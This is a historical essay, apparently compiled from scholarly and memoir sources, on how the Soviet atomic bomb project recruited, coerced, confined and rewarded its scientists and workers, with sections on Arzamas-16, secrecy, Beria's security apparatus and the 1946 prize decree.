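# How the Soviet Union staffed its atomic bomb project: closed cities, privileges and coercion

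## The Soviet bomb project and its shortage of people

The Soviet atomic bomb project began in September 1942 as a small research effort and became the country's top priority after the United States destroyed Hiroshima in August 1945. It tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, its first thermonuclear weapon in August 1953 and a two-stage hydrogen bomb in November 1955. By 1951 more than 600,000 people worked for the project in one way or another, in a country that had lost 26 or 27 million people in the war.

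Soviet research in nuclear physics began before the bomb project. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), the historian David Holloway explained that most of the key scientists came from Leningrad, especially from the Leningrad Physico-Technical Institute under Abram Ioffe. Igor Kurchatov, who later led the science of the whole project, worked there, as did Yulii Khariton, later head of the weapons laboratory, and the theorist Yakov Zeldovich. By 1941 Khariton and Zeldovich had calculated that the critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, was 10 kilograms. The work nearly stopped after Germany invaded.

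### A laboratory that could not hire

On 28 September 1942 Stalin signed a directive, which Ioffe had drafted, to find out whether a uranium bomb was possible. Kurchatov became the project's scientific head early in 1943, with some reluctance, because he doubted that a bomb could be ready before the war ended and wanted to do something useful for the front. His institute in Moscow, Laboratory No. 2, dates from April 1943.

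The Soviet bomb project had great trouble finding staff. *The Staffing Issue of the Soviet Atomic Project* (Melnikova, 2020), which draws on declassified personnel papers, describes a laboratory that recruited mostly through Kurchatov's acquaintances. The army at first released the physicist Georgy Flerov, who had pressed for uranium work to resume during the war, for only six months. When Mikhail Pervukhin, the deputy head of government who then looked after the project, asked other agencies for engineers and workers, many answered that it was "not possible". One laboratory waited half a year for the ten skilled workers it needed to build an experimental diffusion unit. Pervukhin, Kurchatov and two other senior physicists complained to their superiors, but the men arrived only after a special letter from Vyacheslav Molotov, Stalin's deputy on the State Defence Committee, which ran the country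 during the war.

Responsibility for the project passed from Molotov to Lavrentiy Beria in 1944 (Melnikova dates the change to the middle of the year, Holloway to the end). Beria headed the NKVD, the ministry that ran the political police and the labour camps. In a letter to Beria of 29 September 1944, Kurchatov contrasted the enormous concentration of scientists and engineers abroad with the situation in the Soviet Union, which he called "completely unsatisfactory".

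The plan for 1945 gave Laboratory No. 2 a staff of 855, over 600 more than the year before, which implies only about 250 people in 1944. Much of the planned growth did not happen, and Melnikova found many documents reporting that specialists had not come or that fewer had come than promised. In May 1945 Beria and Kurchatov wrote to Stalin to ask for expansion, including about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory, counting support staff. Holloway estimates that the entire project then employed around 1,000 people, perhaps fewer. The biologist and historian Zhores Medvedev, in *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag*, counts only 500 people in the whole Soviet uranium industry at the end of 1944.

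Three months before Hiroshima, the Soviet leadership had good intelligence about the American bomb, a capable group of physicists, and a project about the size of one factory. Holloway infers that the leaders did not yet consider the project urgent, and the size of the May request is consistent with that.

### After Hiroshima: who ran the project

On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed the edict that turned the research effort into a crash programme. The top-secret edict (Soviet State Defense Committee, 1945) set up two bodies. The Special Committee, chaired by Beria, directed everything from geological surveys to the bomb. Only two of its nine members, Kurchatov and Pyotr Kapitsa, were physicists. The First Chief Directorate, subordinate to the committee, managed the plants, laboratories and design offices.

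Several clauses dealt with staffing. The Special Committee would decide how many workers the Directorate needed, and the state planning agency had to provide for them. The Directorate's institutes and factories no longer had to register their staff with the financial authorities. Within ten days the Committee had to propose which research institutes and enterprises to transfer whole to the Directorate, whereas the wartime laboratory that preceded it had begged ministries for mechanics. No outside organisation or individual could interfere in the Directorate's work, or even ask about it, without special permission.

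Stalin headed this structure and signed the major decisions himself. In January 1946 he told Kurchatov to work "on a Russian scale" and not to spare expense. Beria ran the project day to day and also directed the foreign intelligence work that supported it. Boris Vannikov gave up his post as minister for munitions to head the First Chief Directorate. His first deputy, Avraami Zavenyagin, also sat on the Special Committee and on its Technical Council, which vetted scientific proposals.

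Kurchatov was scientific adviser for every part of the project, which Holloway considers a wider role than any one scientist had in the Manhattan Project. Khariton took over the weapons laboratory when it opened in the spring of 1946 and remained its scientific director until 1992. He was Jewish, he had a doctorate from Cambridge, Lenin had exiled his father, and his mother was living in Jerusalem. This background made him an unlikely choice for Stalin's police to accept, but the project had very few people who could do his work.

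Security officers also controlled much of the personnel system. According to Melnikova, former NKVD staff made up the Directorate's personnel department, an NKVD general was the Directorate's deputy head for personnel until 1951, and the Ministry of State Security checked candidates' questionnaires. The CIA's *Cold War Atomic Intel* reports that state security generals held key management posts at the institutes and plants. Each nuclear plant had an officer titled "Beria's representative", who acted as a sort of deputy director and watched everyone else.

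The pressure to hire came partly from the timetable. Kurchatov first promised results in 1947, and Beria had to tell Stalin that the project would miss the date. The first experimental reactor started up in Moscow in December 1946 and the first production reactor, in the Urals, in June 1948. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, behind schedule but soon enough to astonish Americans.

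### 600,000 people

Six months after its creation the First Chief Directorate had 17,500 people on its books. Official figures for 1951, which Holloway cites, show how far the project had grown by then:

| Part of the project | People in 1951 |
|---|---|
| Uranium mining in Eastern Europe, mainly East Germany | 200,000 |
| Uranium prospecting and mining inside the Soviet Union | more than 100,000 |
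| Construction | more than 200,000 |
| Weapons laboratory, enrichment plants, plutonium production and similar sites | about 100,000 |

The two totals are not directly comparable because the first covers only the Directorate's own staff, but other counts make the later figure believable. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995) reports a 1950 CIA estimate of up to 460,000 workers. Melnikova quotes a figure of about 600,000 for the period after 1953, when a new ministry took over the industry. A second study by Melnikova, *Human Resources of the Soviet Atomic Project*, puts atomic employment at about 0.3 per cent of the Soviet population. Smaller numbers in the literature usually cover only one part of the work. For example, *Trinity at Dubna*, by the American weapons specialists Reed and Kramish, gives 63,000 people in the early drive to mine Soviet uranium and 45,000 workers, plus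 uncounted thousands of prisoners, on the first production reactor.

Half of the 1951 workforce was looking for uranium or digging it up. The Manhattan Project could draw on ore from the Belgian Congo, but in August 1945 the Soviet leadership did not know where its uranium would come from. Its geologists did not establish until 1946 how much lay in the Erzgebirge, the mountains on the southern edge of the Soviet zone of Germany. The deposits in Central Asia were poor and remote, so working them took a great many people. Donkeys carried the ore down mountain paths in loads of 75 to 100 kilograms. Medvedev writes that by the end of 1945 the Central Asian combine had processed about 10,000 tonnes of ore to get seven tonnes of concentrate.

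The table sorts people by task but omits their legal status, which matters more for understanding how the state got them. Holloway (2004), in *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, a review of a book by the industry veteran Arkadii Kruglov, says that many of the construction workers were prisoners. Melnikova rejects the claim in some publications that prisoners made up half of the project's workforce, and finds that the project gradually moved away from forced labour. Holloway and Melnikova can both be right, since construction workers were only about a third of the total. The share of prisoners also varied widely between sites. By Medvedev's figures, 7,210 of the 18,000 workers at the Central Asian uranium combine in 1950 were prisoners (about 40%).

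### Two different shortages

A miner and a nuclear physicist were both hard to get in 1945, for unrelated reasons.

The Soviet Union probably had a few hundred specialists at most who understood chain reactions, since Laboratory No. 2, the project's scientific centre, had only about 250 people in 1944, including mechanics and technicians. Soviet universities had trained far fewer nuclear physicists and radiochemists than other scientists, because before the war officials considered these fields impractical and of no use to the government. In July 1944 Kurchatov and Pervukhin told Beria that the work was outgrowing the supply of specialists and asked for a broad training programme. A decree on training nuclear physicists followed in February 1945. Since new students would take years to train, recruiters also searched the military fronts for former physics students of Moscow State University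 and brought them back to its department of the atomic nucleus for retraining.

The government could not train another physicist of Khariton's ability by 1947, and such a scientist was of little use in the laboratory if he withheld his ideas. The leading scientists therefore had some bargaining power, at least while the project needed them.

The project was also short of miners. The Soviet Union had plenty of people who could do the work, but they did not want to do it in the mountains of Tajikistan, where the mines had no housing. In 1943 the government tried to send 18 physicists and chemists there permanently and 450 students for the holidays, a plan that Medvedev calls unrealistic. Volunteers did not come forward either.

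### What the state could do to a worker

The project recruited free workers mainly through the Communist Party. Melnikova describes two routes. In the first, the Central Committee or the government sent a regional party committee a list of the trades and numbers needed. The committee chose the people, but it was often so poorly informed that it had to ask Moscow where to send them. In the second, a recruiter from the project travelled to the region and met the party's first secretary, who summoned the local factory directors and told them to give up anyone the recruiter chose. The recruiter then toured the factories and drew up a list.

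Directors quietly resisted by hiding their best people, offering the ones they wanted to get rid of, and sending fewer than they owed or sending them late. Sometimes they argued openly and won. In November 1946 the government ordered Leningrad's city administration to transfer 500 skilled workers from local workshops to the Elektrosila plant. A city official wrote to Beria that these workers were mostly tailors, weavers and shoemakers, who would need retraining anyway, and proposed recruiting unemployed and demobilised Leningraders instead. Beria agreed. Melnikova concludes that the project could accept a refusal if whoever refused had strong reasons and, above all, another way to fill the places.

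Individuals resisted too. Some asked their bosses or the regional party committee to intervene, some used connections, some never turned up, and some claimed to have lost their assignment papers. Melnikova finds that a person could avoid an assignment without punishment, usually through a formal complaint to Stalin, Beria or another top leader, and that it helped to be easy to replace. She adds that this leniency did not extend to ordinary employees. Her evidence shows that the project could not recruit anyone it liked, contrary to the popular picture, but people had far less freedom to refuse a job than they would in a free labour market.

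On 8 December 1944 Stalin handed uranium mining and processing to the NKVD, which ran the Gulag, the network of forced labour camps. According to Medvedev, this settled the staffing question. By August 1945 the Central Asian combine had 2,295 prisoners at work, whom the NKVD had picked from different camps for their experience in mining, chemistry and technical trades. Igor Golovin, Kurchatov's deputy, recalled in 1989 that prisoners had also put up the building for the first reactor in Moscow, and that the institute's club had once been a prison with machine-gun towers at the corners.

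The "special settlers" ranked between free workers and convicts. They were people whom the state had deported, often as whole nationalities, and confined to assigned places. The NKVD sent deported Crimean Tatars to the uranium combine. It also kept Moldavians there after 1948, when they had regained the right to go home, on the ground that they might reveal the secret of the mines. Medvedev calls this detention illegal even under Soviet rules.

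Two institutions of this system recur throughout the project's history. A *sharashka* was a research or design institute whose specialists were prisoners working under guard. A *closed city* was a fenced settlement, left off public maps, which nobody could enter or leave without a permit. Its residents could be free citizens with good jobs. The two best known are Arzamas-16 at Sarov, which housed Khariton's weapons laboratory KB-11, and Chelyabinsk-40 in the Urals, which produced plutonium. The secrecy around them lasted for decades, and Holloway believes that the public did not learn what Khariton did for a living until the 1980s.

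## Arzamas-16: how weapon designers were chosen, moved and watched

In early 1946 the bomb's designers worked in Laboratory No. 2, the Institute of Chemical Physics and several armaments design offices. The project's leaders wanted one centre, with workshops and test grounds next to the laboratories. Kurchatov, Khariton and General Pavel Zernov looked for a site and chose Sarov, a small town around a famous monastery that had closed after the 1917 revolution.

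Sarov suited the project mainly because so little was there. Shamberg (2001), in *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, writes that Stalin wanted the centre close to Moscow but no closer than 400 kilometres, which is about Sarov's distance from the city. Forest surrounded the town, few people lived nearby, and a factory of the former munitions ministry provided a starting point. The government gave the centre 215 square kilometres. The area had hardly any buildings or equipment that a weapons laboratory could use, so laboratories, workshops and housing had to be built.

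On 9 April 1946 the Council of Ministers turned one section of Laboratory No. 2 into Design Bureau No. 11, or KB-11, and placed it at Sarov. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Soviet Closed Cities* (2017) gives the date as 13 April, but Shamberg cites the decree itself. A second decree, on 21 June, gave KB-11 ten days to draw up the technical requirements for a plutonium bomb and a uranium bomb. KB-11 had to design the main parts by July 1947 and have experimental models ready by that September. Its laboratories did not begin work until the spring of 1947, so the timetable was unrealistic, and Khariton and Zernov had to recruit while the site was still under construction.

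### The scientist and the general

The April decree released Zernov from his post as a deputy minister for transport machinery and made him director of KB-11, with Khariton as chief designer. Khariton, under Kurchatov's scientific leadership, was responsible for the bomb, and Zernov ran the organisation that would build it.

*Lev Altshuler's Extreme States* (2011), a volume about one of the leading physicists at Sarov, prints a selection of declassified KB-11 files. Officials writing about limits on travel, or about an employee's arrest, addressed Zernov, the director. A November 1950 memorandum on personnel calls the place "Comrade Zernov's" site. But when someone proposed removing a scientist in 1952, Khariton, the scientific head, wrote the assessment of the man's work and sent it to Beria. The selection is small, and its editors chose it for a book about one man, but it suggests that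 the director handled travel and personnel, while the scientific head could appeal directly to Beria on behalf of a particular person.

This mattered for recruitment because neither Zernov nor the security officers could tell a good physicist from a mediocre one.

### From invitation to arrival

The earliest designers came largely because Khariton knew them or their work. Lev Altshuler had studied at Moscow State University and was serving as an army aircraft mechanic when the authorities recalled him to work at the Academy of Sciences. He met Khariton and Zeldovich there, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. He and his friend Veniamin Tsukerman had developed equipment for taking X-ray pictures of very fast events, and during the war Tsukerman had filmed a bullet leaving a gun barrel. In a plutonium bomb, explosives squeeze a ball of metal within millionths of a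 second, so the designers needed people who could record events that fast. Khariton invited both men to join in 1946, as Lev's son Boris Altshuler recounts in *Soviet Atomic Project and FIAN* (2022), the fullest recent account from the family.

For the hydrogen bomb the government used a more formal route. Zeldovich's group was struggling with the bomb's design, and on 10 June 1948 the Council of Ministers ordered several institutes to set up support groups. Igor Tamm headed the one at the Lebedev Physical Institute (FIAN) in Moscow, with Semyon Belenky as his deputy and Vitaly Ginzburg, Yuri Romanov, Andrei Sakharov and Efim Fradkin as members. The decree also instructed the Leningrad theorist Vladimir Fock to take part. Khariton and Zeldovich set the group's tasks, and Sakharov remembered Belenky saying gloomily that their job was to kiss Zeldovich's ass.

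Security vetting started before anyone moved. Lidia Pariyskaya, a mathematician who did calculations for the FIAN group, remembered rumours that a mysterious general had appeared at the institute, although the war was over. Someone then brought her a long questionnaire. Her superiors conferred in low voices, and the younger staff had to move to a cubbyhole behind a glass partition in the corridor. Nobody told her what the work was for, and she did not ask.

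The order to move could come long after the work had begun. Tamm's group worked in Moscow for almost two years before about half of it went to Sarov. Tamm received his instructions in April 1950 and flew there, and Romanov and Sakharov also moved. Belenky stayed behind because he was very ill. Ginzburg also stayed, although he had supplied the idea for the fuel of the first Soviet thermonuclear weapon. He saw Sarov only once, as a member of a visiting commission in June 1955. The project could therefore use a theorist without moving him, at least when his part consisted of calculations.

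Altshuler went to Sarov in 1946, and his son Boris, born in 1939, lived there from 1947 to 1956, according to Against Child Trafficking's *Boris Altshuler*. The family apparently joined Altshuler after some months, once the laboratories were opening.

Later recruits arrived by more ordinary routes. Pavlovsky (1991), in a memoir of Sakharov, says that he came to the site at the end of 1951, just after graduating from Kharkov University, and joined Flerov's department. By then KB-11 was established and could hire new graduates. It could also borrow eminent people for fixed periods. Drawing on the documents, Vlasova (2000) reports in *An Academician at the Object* that the mathematician Mikhail Lavrentyev worked there from May 1953 to May 1955 and then part-time from Moscow for another year.

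Some people turned the work down. In his interview with the Atomic Heritage Foundation, Holloway said that scientists could refuse to join, though it would have been dangerous to explain their reasons in public. This fits the bargaining over skilled workers in Leningrad, where a quiet excuse could succeed. Recruiters found it a nuisance when a scientist preferred his own research, but they would have treated open objection to the bomb as a political matter.

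### How the fence went up

The authorities sealed the site in stages. The files in the Altshuler volume and Shamberg's account of the decrees give the following sequence.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 16 July 1946 | Pavel Meshik, a security general in the First Chief Directorate, writes to Zernov about limiting trips away from the site, both official and personal |
| 24 December 1946 | An official complains of hooliganism by prisoners and negligence by their guards |
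| 27 December 1946 | The site's management orders a stricter security regime |
| 17 February 1947 | Stalin signs the decree that makes KB-11 a closed zone |
| 14 November 1947 | A state security officer reports on breaches of secrecy |
| 15 September 1948 | State security reports the arrest of the site's head of construction for disclosing a state secret |
| 24 July 1950 | The acting head of the site's political department writes to Georgy Malenkov, a senior party leader, about removing former prisoners from the zone |

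Officials limited travel in July 1946, seven months before the decree on the fence. KB-11 barely existed then, and the institutes that worked for it were mostly in Moscow, so officials had reason to worry about staff travelling back and forth. The order of December 1946 came only three days after the complaint about prisoners. The first tightening of the rules may therefore have had more to do with the convicts building the town than with the physicists, though the dates do not prove a connection.

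The February 1947 decree brought the fence, military guards and strict checks on staff. Residents were forbidden to use the name Sarov for about forty years. The site's cover names included Object-550, Base-112, Kremlev and Arzamas-75, and the people who worked there called it "the Object". An early name, Arzamas-60, revealed that the site was 60 kilometres from the town of Arzamas, so officials changed the number to 16. They also removed the residents from the census. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, the isolation was complete by 1948.

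How easily a person could leave a closed city depended on who he was. The museum writes that many inhabitants never left. But Tamm returned to Moscow in 1954, a year after the test of the bomb he had come to work on, and Lavrentyev was able to make his post part-time. Boris Altshuler left in 1956 and took a physics degree at Moscow University. All three belonged to scientific families and had flats, posts or university places to go to. Former prisoners had none of these to go to, and the letter to Malenkov suggests that the political department regarded them as a security problem even after they had served their sentences.

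The 1948 arrest shows that free employees were at risk too. The head of construction was senior, but his skills were easier to replace than a weapons designer's.

### What a designer was allowed to know

Officials used code words from the beginning. The April 1946 decree described KB-11's product as "experimental rocket engines", and officials called the bomb the RDS. According to Khariton, one of Beria's generals made up the abbreviation to stand for "Stalin's rocket engine". Plutonium was called heavy fuel, uranium-235 light fuel, explosives diesel fuel and an electric detonator a synchronous plug. The list of laboratories the government approved in June 1946 included one for fuel and another for spark plugs, so an outsider who saw it might have taken KB-11 for an engine works.

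Inside the fence, scientists had to write their reports by hand because the authorities did not trust typists, and they used code words for sensitive terms, such as "zero points" for neutrons. When Sakharov visited in 1949, Zeldovich told him that secrets were everywhere and that he would be better off knowing less about matters that did not concern him. Zeldovich added that Khariton had taken on the burden of knowing it all.

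Intelligence from the United States was the secret that most affected the designers. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, had passed the design of the American plutonium bomb to Soviet agents, and the first Soviet bomb was a copy of it. According to Boris Altshuler, the only people at Sarov who knew that such intelligence existed were Khariton, Zeldovich and probably Khariton's deputy Kirill Shchelkin. Kurchatov passed on results without saying where they came from. Many scientists believed that another Soviet group was working on the same problem, and Holloway notes that Kurchatov's reputation for scientific intuition rested partly on stolen documents.

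Lev Altshuler did not know this secret. He, Zeldovich, Evgeny Zababakhin and Konstantin Krupnikov proposed a better design in a paper that insiders call the "Report of Four". The bomb that KB-11 built from it was smaller than the copy of the American bomb and about twice as powerful (40 kilotons against 22). Altshuler kept asking Khariton why they were building the inferior version first, and never got an answer that made sense to him. They built it first because the Americans had already tested it. Beria made the decision, and in Boris Altshuler's view he did so because he knew what Stalin would do to him if the bomb failed. Khariton defended the choice in 1992, saying that speed mattered most, and wrote with a colleague that any other decision would have been "simply flippant".

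Confirming that the American information was genuine took extensive experiment and calculation. Most of the people who did that work did not know they were checking a stolen design, so they could not use that knowledge to save themselves work. Compartmentalization protected Soviet agents abroad, but it caused duplicated effort at KB-11 and, forty years later, bad feeling. Holloway recalls that the veterans found it awkward to discover that Khariton had known and had not told them.

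### Life at the Object, and who remembered it

Residents joked that they lived in "Los Arzamas". Altshuler called their city the centre of a "white archipelago" of nuclear sites, in contrast to the archipelago of the camps, and said that the families there lived very well. People at the sites were exempt from military service and shielded from shortages. Tamm's group ate breakfast and lunch together, went skiing and swimming, and played chess variants in the evenings. Tamm also listened regularly to the BBC in English and Russian and told the others the news over meals. Sakharov considered this quite unusual for the time, and it is odd for one of the most heavily guarded places in the country. Either the informers missed it or someone decided to tolerate it because Tamm was valuable to the project.

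Prisoners lived close by because Gulag labour largely built the closed cities. According to Boris Altshuler, Beria did not tolerate a love affair between a scientist doing top-secret work and a woman prisoner.

Almost everything known about what it was like to be at Arzamas-16 comes from memoirs, and nearly all of these were written long afterwards. Spiering (1993), introducing a German collection of interviews with Sarov scientists, wrote that the secrecy around Soviet nuclear weapons had begun to loosen only in the previous two or three years. The memoirists were therefore describing events from about forty years earlier, knowing that the bombs had worked and that no nuclear war had followed.

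This probably affected how they explained their motives. Altshuler wrote about walking in Moscow on a sunny day in the summer of 1946 with a friend who had commanded artillery in the war. The friend looked at the people out strolling and said that he saw them turn into the shadows of people evaporated in an atomic explosion. For anyone who understood the coming era, Altshuler wrote, building a Soviet bomb to restore the world balance became a "categorical imperative". The fear is easy to believe a year after Hiroshima, but the idea of balance may have come later. Sakharov, writing 34 years after he joined the work, said that he and his colleagues learned concepts such as strategic equilibrium and mutual deterrence only "over time", and that at first he simply felt like a soldier in a scientific war.

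The witnesses' accounts are also not independent. In the 2011 volume, Altshuler writes about Khariton, Zeldovich and Tsukerman, Tsukerman writes about Altshuler, and Tsukerman and his wife, Zinaida Azarkh, join Altshuler in recalling Zababakhin. They were friends who had told each other these stories for decades, so agreement between two of them is weaker evidence than agreement between strangers. Many were also responding to former intelligence officers, who claimed after 1991 that spies deserved the main credit for the Soviet bomb. This gave the physicists a motive to stress their own work, which makes Khariton's admission that the first bomb was a copy more credible.

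Memoirs are good evidence of who invited whom, what people joked about and what frightened them, but poor evidence of how the selection worked as a whole, because physicists who failed the vetting never worked at Sarov and so left no memoirs of it. Those who did write memoirs could not know what informers had reported about them.

### Khariton and Beria's men

Khariton and the other leading scientists had round-the-clock bodyguards, who protected men the state could not replace and also knew where they went and whom they met. Informers worked among the ordinary staff, and Beria's representatives were placed above them. Reed and Kramish compare the nuclear world of those years to a feudal society in which the designers were the nobility and the security services received the respect once given to the clergy.

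Beria had particular reason to watch people, because he could not check their physics. He dealt with this partly by seeking second opinions. The physicist Mikhail Meshcheryakov, whom the Soviet Union had sent to observe the American tests in the Pacific in 1946, watched the first Soviet test in August 1949 from some kilometres away. Shortly after the explosion, Beria drove over to ask him whether it had looked like the American ones. On another occasion, Anatoly Alexandrov, a senior physicist, showed Beria a piece of plutonium at the plant that produced it. Beria asked how he could be sure it was plutonium, and Alexandrov told him to feel how warm it was. When Beria objected that somebody could have heated it, Alexandrov invited him to stay all night and see that it did not cool down, but Beria walked off.

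Khariton's Jewish family and foreign ties made him vulnerable in this system. In his autobiography of 25 February 1947, eight days after Stalin signed the decree on the closed zone, he wrote that his father was a journalist and his mother an actress, and that he had worked at the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge from 1926 to 1928.

In the late 1940s Khariton attended a banquet at one of the nuclear plants in the Urals and sat next to Beria's local representative. After several toasts the officer told Khariton that he had no idea how many letters came in about him. "But don't worry. I don't believe any of them." Khariton told this to Holloway many years later, so the wording is uncertain. The officer may well have meant to be kind, but he was also letting Khariton know that the security service read letters about him and that his safety depended on the service continuing to disbelieve them.

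Holloway argues that Beria protected the Jewish scientists because they were useful, and would have done so only as long as they were. Beria had no objection to antisemitic policy as such. Khariton seems to have understood that this protection was conditional. When his grandson asked about his dealings with Beria, Khariton answered that whenever he had to talk with Beria, he clearly understood that this was the most terrible person he had ever met.

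### The Altshuler affair

In August 1948 the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, won the party's backing at a session of the Academy of Agricultural Sciences, and Soviet geneticists lost their posts and laboratories. Physics also had ideological opponents, who considered relativity and quantum mechanics "idealist" and un-Marxist. Vizgin (1999) argues that physicists used the bomb as a "nuclear shield" to save their field from the fate of biology. A national conference planned for May 1949 to condemn modern physics was cancelled. Boris Altshuler relates that a few days earlier NKVD officers woke the physicist Fock at night and flew him to the Kremlin to explain at a blackboard why the bomb needed relativity and quantum mechanics. The cancellation is well established, but the story of the night flight sounds embellished.

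Physics had political protection because the bomb needed it, but genetics did not. A weapons designer who defended genetics was contradicting the party on a subject where his expertise gave him no special standing. Lev Altshuler did so in front of inspectors who had come to Sarov to check the staff. He faced removal but kept his post after Khariton appealed to Beria.

The surviving versions differ over when this happened and who deserves the credit. Sakharov recalled a commission in 1950 and the involvement of Zavenyagin, the deputy head of the First Chief Directorate. A memorandum on personnel work at Zernov's site is dated 20 November 1950, which supports Sakharov on the year of the inspection. But Khariton's assessment for Beria of Altshuler's work, the document closest to the appeal in the usual story, dates from 24 January 1952. According to its title, he wrote it in connection with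 a proposal to remove Altshuler from KB-11.

That leaves a gap of fourteen months. Officials at a secret weapons laboratory seem more likely to have tried twice than to have left a threat of dismissal open for over a year. The first attempt probably ended at Zavenyagin's level, and the second went up to Beria. Memory could easily have merged the two into a single episode with one rescuer. Khariton may also have appealed orally in 1950, which would have left no document.

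In either case, Altshuler's defenders had a practical argument. He was one of four inventors of the improved bomb that KB-11 successfully tested in 1951, so by January 1952 Khariton could cite his part in a working weapon. No rule protected a scientist's opinions about heredity, so Altshuler needed a superior who would vouch for him and who had access to someone powerful enough to overrule the inspectors, which a technician with the same views would not have had.

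He was no more careful afterwards, and his remarks at a debate in 1957 led to two more documents about him. He spent over twenty years at the Object before moving to an institute in Moscow.

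## Pay, prizes and protection: what the state offered scientists

On the evening of 25 January 1946, Stalin met Kurchatov in the Kremlin for about an hour, with Beria and Molotov present. According to *Handwritten notes by Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program* (1946), Stalin said that Soviet scientists were very modest and never noticed that they lived badly. Although the state had suffered greatly, he said, it could always arrange for several thousand people to live well, and for several thousand to live "better than very well", with their own cars and dachas (country houses). He also spoke of prizes for great achievements, such as the bomb.

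At the same meeting someone questioned whether four leading physicists, Ioffe, Alikhanov, Kapitsa and Vavilov, were working for the good of the country. Kurchatov did not record who. He began his notes by praising Stalin's love of Russia and of Lenin, so he may have expected other people to read them. But his account of the prizes is easy to believe, because the government issued a decree on them eight weeks later.

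The government also raised scientists' salaries several-fold after the bombing of Japan. Unlike prizes, which scientists received only if their work succeeded, the higher salary came with the post.

### A price list for the bomb

The Council of Ministers adopted the top-secret prize decree on 21 March 1946. Kozlov (2024), in *Prizes for Scientific Work on Special Government Assignments*, compares it with other Soviet state prizes, which went to the winners of competitions in broad fields. The atomic decree listed particular results and the reward for each, so scientists could know in advance what they would receive for a solution.

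There were five prizes. The sums below are in roubles, and the results are examples from a much longer list.

| Prize | Results that qualified | Leader of the work | Three to five main collaborators, together | Everyone else, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A proven atomic bomb; an industrial method of producing plutonium | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Second | The design of a plutonium plant; an industrial method of making pure uranium metal | 700,000 | 350,000 | 350,000 |
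| Third | A protective coating for uranium rods; equipment to protect people working with atomic installations | 500,000 | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| Fourth | One of the main parts of the bomb; remote control for an atomic plant | 250,000 | 125,000 | 125,000 |
| Fifth | An important measuring instrument; a suggestion that greatly simplified production | 100,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |

At every level the leader received half the money, his closest collaborators a quarter, and the other scientists, engineers, workers and clerks the remaining quarter. If a team with four closest collaborators and 1,000 other staff won the first prize, and each group divided its share equally, the leader would get 1,000,000 roubles, each collaborator 125,000 and each of the others 500.

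Most results had to work before anyone was paid for them. The decree asked for a "proven" bomb design and for production methods that industry had accepted. Stalin had told Kurchatov in January that the work should be quick and crude. In a second translation of the notes on their discussion, *Notes on the discussion between I.V. Kurchatov, lead scientist* (1946), he adds that all great inventions, such as the steam locomotive, started out crude. The decree accordingly offered no prize for elegant design. Pure research could also win the first prize if it produced a fundamental discovery about the atomic nucleus or cosmic rays. The government could pay 10 to 50 per cent of a prize before the final decision, and it did so when engineers were already using the result.

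Leaders could also win things that were hard to buy. The first prize included a car, a furnished house and a dacha anywhere in the Soviet Union, and the title of Hero of Socialist Labour, the country's highest civilian honour. Second-prize winners had to choose between the house and the dacha. Top winners could educate their children at any Soviet institution at state expense. They and their spouses could travel free within the country by rail, water and air for life, and their children could do so until they came of age.

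The first prize also doubled the leader's salary for as long as he worked in the field. This was the only reward designed to keep people in the project, because a scientist who left would lose the extra pay but not his house.

The list also included permission to go abroad. A first-prize winner could make a research trip of three to six months every three years, and a second-prize winner every five. Kozlov sees this as a sign of the restrictions of the time, since scientists elsewhere would hardly have considered a foreign trip a state reward. The promise soon lost most of its value. From 1947 the authorities handled applications to attend foreign conferences so slowly that scientists nearly always missed the deadline, and Kozlov's account of what the winners received in 1949 does not mention foreign trips.

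Officials could show the decree only to staff of organisations that were working on atomic energy or might join the work, and only the parts that concerned them. A chemist might therefore learn the prize for a method of extracting plutonium but not the prize for the bomb. These restrictions were awkward for an incentive scheme, but recruiters could still use the sums to attract people who had not yet joined.

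### What the winners received in October 1949

Beria reported to Stalin on 28 October 1949, two months after the first test. The state awarded orders and titles on 29 October, according to the Presidential Library's *The first Soviet atom bomb was tested*. In a separate resolution, the Council of Ministers granted money, houses and cars, and awarded 54 Stalin Prizes, the main state prizes for science, to 177 people.

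Kurchatov and Khariton each received a million roubles, though Kurchatov had already received half of his in earlier payments. Four men received 700,000 each: Nikolai Dollezhal, who designed the production reactor; Vitaly Khlopin, whose institute worked out how to extract the plutonium; Andrei Bochvar, who led the work on plutonium metal; and Nikolaus Riehl, a German specialist in uranium metal. Only these six men got double salaries. Khariton's deputy Shchelkin and the chemist Alexander Vinogradov received 250,000 each.

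The government promised to build Kurchatov and Khariton a furnished house and a dacha each. Dollezhal, Khlopin and Bochvar could choose either a house or a dacha, and nine more people, including Zeldovich, Flerov and Shchelkin, were to have dachas. The awards also included twelve cars. Two were ZIS-110s, the best cars Soviet industry made, and nine were the more modest Pobeda. Some of the winners already had their cars.

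Fourteen people received a house or a dacha for their work on the first bomb, although Stalin had talked of several thousand living "better than very well". Most prizewinners received cash, free travel and schooling for their children, which were still substantial benefits in 1949.

The resolution did not follow the 1946 price list very closely. On that list, a protective coating for uranium rods was a third-prize result, worth 500,000 roubles to the leader alone. In 1949 Professor Ambartsumyan received 100,000 roubles for such a coating and six colleagues received 25,000 each, a total of 250,000. None of the seven became a Stalin Prize laureate for it, while three other men who received only 15,000 roubles each became laureates of the second degree. Kozlov does not examine the reasons for such differences. Earlier payments may explain part of the gap in the coating case, but officials seem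 to have treated the listed sums as a guide and decided for themselves what a contribution was worth.

That would fit how the project generally worked. Artemov (2020) writes in *Components of the Success of the Soviet Atomic Project* that the Special Committee chose both rewards and punishments at its own discretion. Scientists could not sue for a reward, such as a dacha, that they did not receive.

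The honours were also secret. A Stalin Prize normally made its winner famous, but laureates in the bomb project received no public recognition. They could still use the money and the car, and the title could impress colleagues who had clearance.

### The list that nobody has found

Soviet scientists later told a story about these awards. Before the test, Beria supposedly drew up a list of punishments in case it failed, with execution for some people and ten or twenty years in prison for others. When the bomb worked, the story goes, he crossed out "execution" and wrote in "Hero of Socialist Labour". Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, carries a version in which Beria gave the highest awards to the men he would have shot first.

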